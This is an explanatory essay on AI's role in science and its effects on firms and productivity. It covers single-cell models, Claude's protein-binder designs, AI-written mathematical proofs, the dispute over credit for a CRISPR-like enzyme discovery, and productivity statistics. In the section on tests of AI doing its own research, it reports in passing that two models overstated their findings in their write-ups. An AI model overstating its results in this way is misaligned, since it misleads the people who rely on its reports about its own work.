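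*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the best-known single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, without further training. Both often did worse than established statistical methods at sorting cells by type, and sometimes worse than keeping only the genes whose activity varies most.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested the models on a task closer to what their developers had promised. In an existing experiment, biologists had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models had to predict how switching on a new pair would change the activity of the cell's other genes. They were compared with a simple method that adds the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale, so if one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and the other triples it, the method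 predicts a sixfold rise. None of the seven deep-learning models, five of which were pretrained on large collections of cells, beat this method. Pretraining on profiles of undisturbed cells helped little, and less than pretraining on other experiments of the same kind.

That difference may exist because protein sequences carry a record of billions of years of failed and successful mutations, so a model that predicts their hidden letters learns from something like experiments. A profile of an undisturbed cell shows which genes are active together, but not which would change if someone interfered. Developers have since turned to experimental data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported in June 2025 that its model State outperformed simple baselines after training on more than 100 million cells that scientists had deliberately disturbed. If this explanation is right,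 learning from unlabelled data works in science where natural processes have already tested many variations, and other areas need deliberate experiments.

### General models that run the specialist ones

General models such as Claude can operate these specialist programs, and the results then depend on reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports the largest test so far with laboratory results. The task was to design binders, small proteins that latch on to a target protein, as many medicines do. People gave Claude a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, access to the design programs, and up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced processors for a single 48-hour session covering all the targets. After that they only approved requests and kept the machines running. Claude chose where on each target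 the binders should attach, ran the programs, and picked the final designs.

Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 attached to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. A typical campaign succeeds with 10% to 15% of designs, so a laboratory has to test about eight, on average, to get one binder. At Claude's overall rate of 27%, it has to test fewer than four.

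The test verified its results well but was less demanding in difficulty, since most of the targets are standard ones that researchers have studied for years. Anthropic did tell Claude to check that its designs were original. For at least six of the targets, Claude produced designs that bind as tightly as a drug needs to. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface attached to it. A binder is only the first step towards a drug. Other methods also deserve part of the credit, because the programs that propose and check protein structures learned mainly from structures that people had determined by experiment, which served as labels.

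In the second test in Anthropic's report, Claude received raw instrument files from a contract laboratory and returned an analysis of a compound within 25 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It first reported that four signals had vanished after a follow-up test, when only two had, but corrected the mistake itself. The laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, though each spectrum took only about two minutes of hands-on work, according to its records. Most of the four days was presumably spent waiting, and faster analysis would shorten the wait only if the laboratory reorganised its queue.

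Experts may also have to supply knowledge that nobody has written down. When a team working with the Undiagnosed Diseases Network used Claude to diagnose rare diseases, Claude's approach differed substantially from a clinician's. According to Anthropic, Claude performed well after the team interviewed an expert, wrote down each step of the diagnosis, and gave it those steps.

### Proofs

Mathematics has moved fastest because researchers don't have to wait for laboratory experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents were solving several Erdős problems a month. These are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had been open for decades. Claude had also improved a long-standing lower bound on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. By the end of November, AI had settled several famous problems.

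One of these concerns the permanent of a matrix. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables, the minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant quick to compute, but nobody had found a similar shortcut for the permanent. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so no such shortcut exists. This conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result, "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

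A day later OpenAI released solutions to two long-standing problems in optimisation. In October it had published a proof that a simplified version of the theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem.

The checks on these results are unusually reliable. Both proofs about the permanent have versions in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For the October proof, a committee of five outside experts did so and accepted the result, but said it did not properly credit the human work it builds on. In all these cases people had posed the question long before, and had often worked out a good part of the route to the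 answer.

The proofs are strong evidence that AI can do original research of the highest quality in one field, but weaker evidence about its effect on the economy. One of the optimisation results is a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, which airlines and refineries use to plan their operations. The number of steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. This matters to theorists but may not make it faster than the software that companies already use.

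### The enzyme and the dispute over credit

Biology is a harder test of independent discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The company said Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they worked. They ran for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions without human input, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

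The notable find came from a side investigation, when an agent looking at the raw DNA sequence beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system it found occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and between 3 and 21 copies of a short stretch of DNA. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind gene editing.

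Laboratory work confirmed part of this. Anthropic's scientists found that cells copy the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA. In published data from one virus, these pieces made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been working on the same system for four years without publishing. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that the team had used Claude regularly for three of those years and had given it important findings about the enzyme. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly through his team's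 work. Anthropic answered that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested.

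Some evidence supports Anthropic's account. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues examined the session records and found that Claude had identified the system by inspecting its DNA. They also traced the observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings fit the idea that Claude recognised the pattern better than the idea that it recalled it from training, but all of these researchers work for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check what was in the training data. People also narrowed the search by choosing the enzyme family and the database, and by picking the result out of the 19 reports.

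Even if Anthropic is right on every point, comparing one day with four years is misleading, because the Copenhagen team was presumably trying to understand the system as well as find it. Claude shortened the time it took to notice the system, but with CRISPR, going from noticing the repeats to editing genes took about 25 years.

### Tests of AI doing its own research

If AI could do AI research, each generation of models could speed up work on the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who is optimistic about this, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that AI can already automate a major part of the work, since it writes most of the code and increasingly the tests that check it. He cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in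 early 2026.

Tests of the research itself are less favourable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it.

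AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test with more demanding judges. Researchers gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

Two papers and one training method are a very small sample, and the models have improved since. The tests were also hard, since most human researchers would struggle to match a good new method within a few days. Still, the results fit the gap Kapoor and colleagues described between work a computer can check and open-ended work. Google saw a similar limit in its own model. According to FutureSearch, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch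 estimated about a 30% chance that Google would report crossing one by late 2027.

### Has research become more productive?

Famous cases can't show that research as a whole has sped up, because researchers rarely report searches that found nothing. Measures of total output avoid this problem, but they count papers because ideas are harder to count.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Part of the gap must exist because productive scientists with large budgets adopt new tools early. The study also found that AI use was associated with an approximately 5% narrower range of topics. Researchers seem to have moved towards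 questions with plenty of data, where such tools work.

Language models raised the number of papers too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, estimated that scientists who began using the models to write posted between a third and three fifths more manuscripts, depending on the archive. But polished writing stopped being a sign of quality, and among papers written with a model's help, those with more elaborate prose were less likely to be published. Some of the extra output therefore comes from faster writing, and it gives reviewers more to read.

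Neither study measures whether scientists make more discoveries for the same effort, which an invention of a method of invention should allow. In 2025, Baily and colleagues put generative AI in that class based on how researchers could use it, and described the numerical evidence for any productivity gain as only "green shoots".

Unsupervised learning already meets the narrower definition that Cockburn and colleagues used. It lowers the cost of existing research tasks, as with the binders, and it opens up problems that people couldn't tackle before, since no team could read 1.9 billion groups of proteins. The materials rankings and the best protein and DNA models relied mostly on unlabelled data, so the people who expected unsupervised learning to matter in science were right about its reach. There is less evidence that its effects will be large. A laboratory still had to make all 1,320 protein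 designs, and Anthropic expects that much of the delay in developing drugs will come from policy and operations.

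## What firms and the economy show by late 2026

Scientific research is a small part of the economy, so the size and timing of AI's effects will depend mostly on how ordinary firms use it. The evidence that AI has the three marks of a general-purpose technology is stronger than when Baily and colleagues examined them in 2025, but there is still only weak evidence that it has raised productivity across the economy.

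The available statistics on AI cannot isolate the effect of unsupervised learning. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, so it counts a bank that screens payments with a model trained on labelled frauds the same as a law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot. Records from ChatGPT come closer to measuring what learning from unlabelled text has made possible, but ChatGPT also depends on human examples and rewards in its later training.

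### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on who answers the survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares American surveys of firms and workers. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes a survey of the general public, and American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises one of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries.

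| Who answered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, for any business function | End of 2025 | 18% |
| American workers, generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| People in the United States | August 2025 | 55% |
| Businesses in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |

The figure for American firms is low partly because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and small firms generally use AI less (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). Suppose a town has nine shops with five employees each and a hospital with 455. If only the hospital uses AI, 10% of the town's employers use it, but 91% of its workers have an employer that does.

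The Census figure was about 9% in mid-2025, but its doubling in six months overstates the growth in use because the bureau broadened its question. *The Productivity Boom Has Arrived. AI May Not Be the Reason* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) points out that the bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, and now asks about any business function. Growth was fast even before the change. Allen found that the adoption rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Esposito and Zhang's figure for workers had reached 45% by the second quarter of 2026.

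These surveys count users but don't measure how much they use AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of American executives, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Carollo and colleagues likewise found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Firms that pay for the technology are quickly using it more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of text produced by ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025, so they accounted for about half of the total increase. Useful work may have grown less, because longer answers raise the total even if they are no more useful. OpenAI employed or paid everyone who wrote the study.

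### Cheaper and more capable models

Continuing improvement is the easiest mark of a general-purpose technology to document. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two.

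The rate of price decline varies widely between tests. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about threefold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

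Better algorithms explain only part of the fall. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements make models about three times as efficient each year. The remaining factor of roughly four would come from cheaper hardware, lower profit margins and differences in measurement. Hardware may help less for a while, since Soto and colleagues describe fast memory as a growing bottleneck, and Carollo and colleagues report that memory prices have risen as companies fill data centres.

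The Remote Labor Index shows how much more work AI models can now do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

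Freelance projects are easier to hand to an agent than work inside an organisation because the client has already written the brief and collected the files. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work (*Our latest work*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

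Lower prices will speed up adoption only where price is the obstacle. Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of running a model from the cost of fitting it into a firm's systems, which is often high and which nobody observes directly.

### New products and reorganised work

The evidence for complementary innovation is growing but harder to interpret. Fortune (2025), summarising Baily and colleagues, mentions tools that draft medical notes, assist radiologists, help banks decide whom to insure or lend to, and manage electricity grids. It also cites studies in which programmers finished tasks 56% faster and call-centre staff became 14% more productive. Most of these uses speed up tasks that people already did, much as the first electric motors in textile mills turned the old shafts.

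Chatterji and colleagues classified about 8.7 million ChatGPT messages from 973 organisations that had been using the product for six months. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones. Writing, communication and summarising were the most common uses, but employees also used ChatGPT for planning, data analysis, legal work and finance. This range of uses supports the claim that the technology is general, at least for office work. It doesn't show that the organisations had changed how they work, and Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their procedures.

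They also found that American public companies that bought the product were larger and more valuable than those that did not, and spent relatively more on research and overheads. This fits the economists' view that firms need complementary investments to profit from a general-purpose technology. Because the adopters were already different, simply comparing them with other firms would exaggerate the effect of AI.

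There are some signs of reorganisation. Chatterji and colleagues cite Kim and Koning (2026), who found that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, with fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers. Another study they cite found that people who use AI intensively take on a wider range of tasks and spend more of their time checking its work. These new firms and jobs resemble the redesigned factories of the 1920s more than a chatbot in an old office does. But start-ups employ few people, and these studies mostly covered highly technical workers.

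The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed said their gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, not lower costs. If they are right, Acemoglu's calculation misses much of the benefit, because it counts only cost savings on existing tasks. But the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. Managers also have reasons to sound confident. Firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), even though its effect on the national figures is unclear.

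### The pickup in productivity

American output per hour outside farming grew by 2.3% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has returned to about its long-run rate.

The latest figures are also uncertain. The bureau first estimated growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, then revised it to 2.4%. That revision is about four times the 0.07 percentage points a year that Acemoglu expects from AI.

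Carollo and colleagues, staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to find out how much of the pickup comes from AI. Their paper focuses on generative AI and was published on 12 November 2026, though they did most of the analysis in June. They examined data-centre investment, AI companies' revenue, adoption surveys and the prices of goods that data centres need. For jobs and productivity, they reviewed other researchers' studies.

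They found clear effects on investment and prices, large enough to raise overall inflation. The effects on employment were small and mixed, mainly among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. The effect on national productivity growth also appeared small.

Skeptics attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth to earlier causes. Most of the rise came before generative AI had spread, so generative AI can't have started it. The adoption figures support this view. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, and the Census Bureau found that fewer than 6% of firms were using AI in early 2024.

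The timing argument is strong for the start of the pickup but weaker for its continuation. AI could have replaced the original causes as they faded, and growth would have looked much the same. To rule this out, researchers need to compare industries that use AI heavily with those that use it little.

Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed found that output per hour grew by about 2.5% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, more than double its rate in the 2010s. But the growth came from a smaller part of the economy. The industries that contributed least, which together produce about 64% of output, added nothing to that growth on balance.

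They then compared each industry's productivity growth with the share of its firms that used AI. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster. Differences in adoption accounted for 19% of the variation between industries, a moderate link. Faster-growing industries may simply have more money to spend on AI.

The link nearly disappeared when they looked at which industries had caused the national pickup. Adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although AI use is less common in manufacturing. This supports Carollo and colleagues' conclusion about the national figures but does not rule out gains within some industries.

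Carollo and colleagues think AI already has all three marks of a general-purpose technology and that it will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects". James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts the finding in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (2026) and also expects the gains to come later.

### Building data centres and using AI

Much of AI's visible effect on the economy comes from spending on AI. In the third quarter of 2026, American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Home building fell, partly because data centres took resources from it.

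This spending adds less to output than the headline figures. When an American company buys $100 million of processors made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to output. Constructing the data centre and writing the software do add to output, because people in the United States do that work. Soto and colleagues estimated the combined effect on output of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, after subtracting imports. The effect was substantial from 2025 to early 2026, but it varied widely from quarter to quarter because imports offset much of the investment.

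Spending of this kind raises demand whether or not the computers ever do anything useful. It raises productivity only when firms use AI to produce more with the same people and equipment. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, made this distinction in a speech covered in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026). He said the building boom was pushing up demand and inflation now, and that productivity gains might lower inflation later, but he gave no date.

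The two effects are hardest to separate in the information sector. Its output per worker rose 13.70% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The sector's growth was about six percentage points above its average of 7.68% a year since 2010.

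The sector employs 1.8% of American workers but produces a larger share of output. If that share is about 5%, six extra points of growth in the sector would add about 0.3 points to national growth. That is about a third of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average of 1.22%, and four times Acemoglu's yearly estimate. If the use of AI had caused all of those 0.3 points, they would seriously challenge his forecast.

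But the sector includes the data centres. Suppose 50 people run a data centre that earns $100 million a year by renting out computers. The owner installs more processors, income rises to $300 million, and the staff grows to 60. Output per worker has risen from $2 million to $5 million because each worker now looks after far more equipment. It would rise just as much if customers got little from the computers they rented. Total factor productivity, which accounts for the added equipment, would rise much less.

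Çakır Melek and Miller's breakdown suggests that the data centres matter to productivity growth. Within the information sector, contributions to that growth had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards data processing and publishing. Publishing includes software companies, which use AI to write code and sell products based on it, so some of the gain may be a genuine productivity gain from AI.

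Soto and colleagues looked at a wider group, combining information, finance, and professional and business services, the industries most exposed to AI. Productivity in this group had grown faster than elsewhere for years. If AI were adding to that growth, the gap should have widened, but by mid-2026 it had not clearly done so.

### One set of figures, two readings

Economists often look at the same numbers and disagree about whether AI's effects are visible in them. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, against 1.46 million in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI's gains were becoming visible, because an economy that keeps growing with hardly any new workers must be producing more per worker. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no trace of AI in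 employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He left open whether AI's effects would follow a J-curve and appear in the figures later.

Data on labour and capital don't settle the question either. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the years to 2025 with 2013–2019. Growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year while output growth barely changed, which could mean that technology was replacing labour. But growth in capital also slowed, which is odd if firms were investing heavily in such technology, unless the statistics miss a large amount of intangible investment. The J-curve assumes they do, so supporters and sceptics can both accept these figures.

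The J-curve predicts weak productivity while firms reorganise, but productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s. Its supporters can reply that growth would have been faster still without the unrecorded spending on reorganisation. That spending is probably too small to have hidden a large gain so far. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so hiding one percentage point of growth for a year would require about $300 billion of extra unrecorded investment. Firms that use AI lightly or not at all are unlikely to have spent that much on reorganising around it. If there is a J-curve, most of the reorganising is probably still to come.

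Some future observations would favour one reading over the other.

| What to watch | If the J-curve is right | If the effects are small |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in industries that use AI but don't sell it, such as finance | Speeds up a few years after firms reorganise | Stays close to its earlier rate |
| The gap in productivity growth between industries more and less exposed to AI | Becomes much wider than before | Stays about the same |
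| National productivity growth once spending on data centres levels off | Holds up or rises | Falls back |
| Firms that have redesigned their work around AI | Grow more productive than similar firms | Gain little beyond faster individual tasks |

Comparing firms would give the earliest answer, because economists wouldn't have to wait for the whole economy to adopt AI. They would need to compare each firm with its own record before adoption, since the early buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise were already larger and spent more on research than other firms. Profit margins are a poorer guide, because competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers.

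Flat national productivity would be evidence against AI as a general-purpose technology only if firms were using AI heavily. If use remains shallow until 2030, disappointing productivity figures will be consistent with both the case for and the case against, as they are now.

None of these observations would refute Hanson's view by itself. He also expects large gains, but only after decades, so a clear acceleration within the next few years would count against his view.
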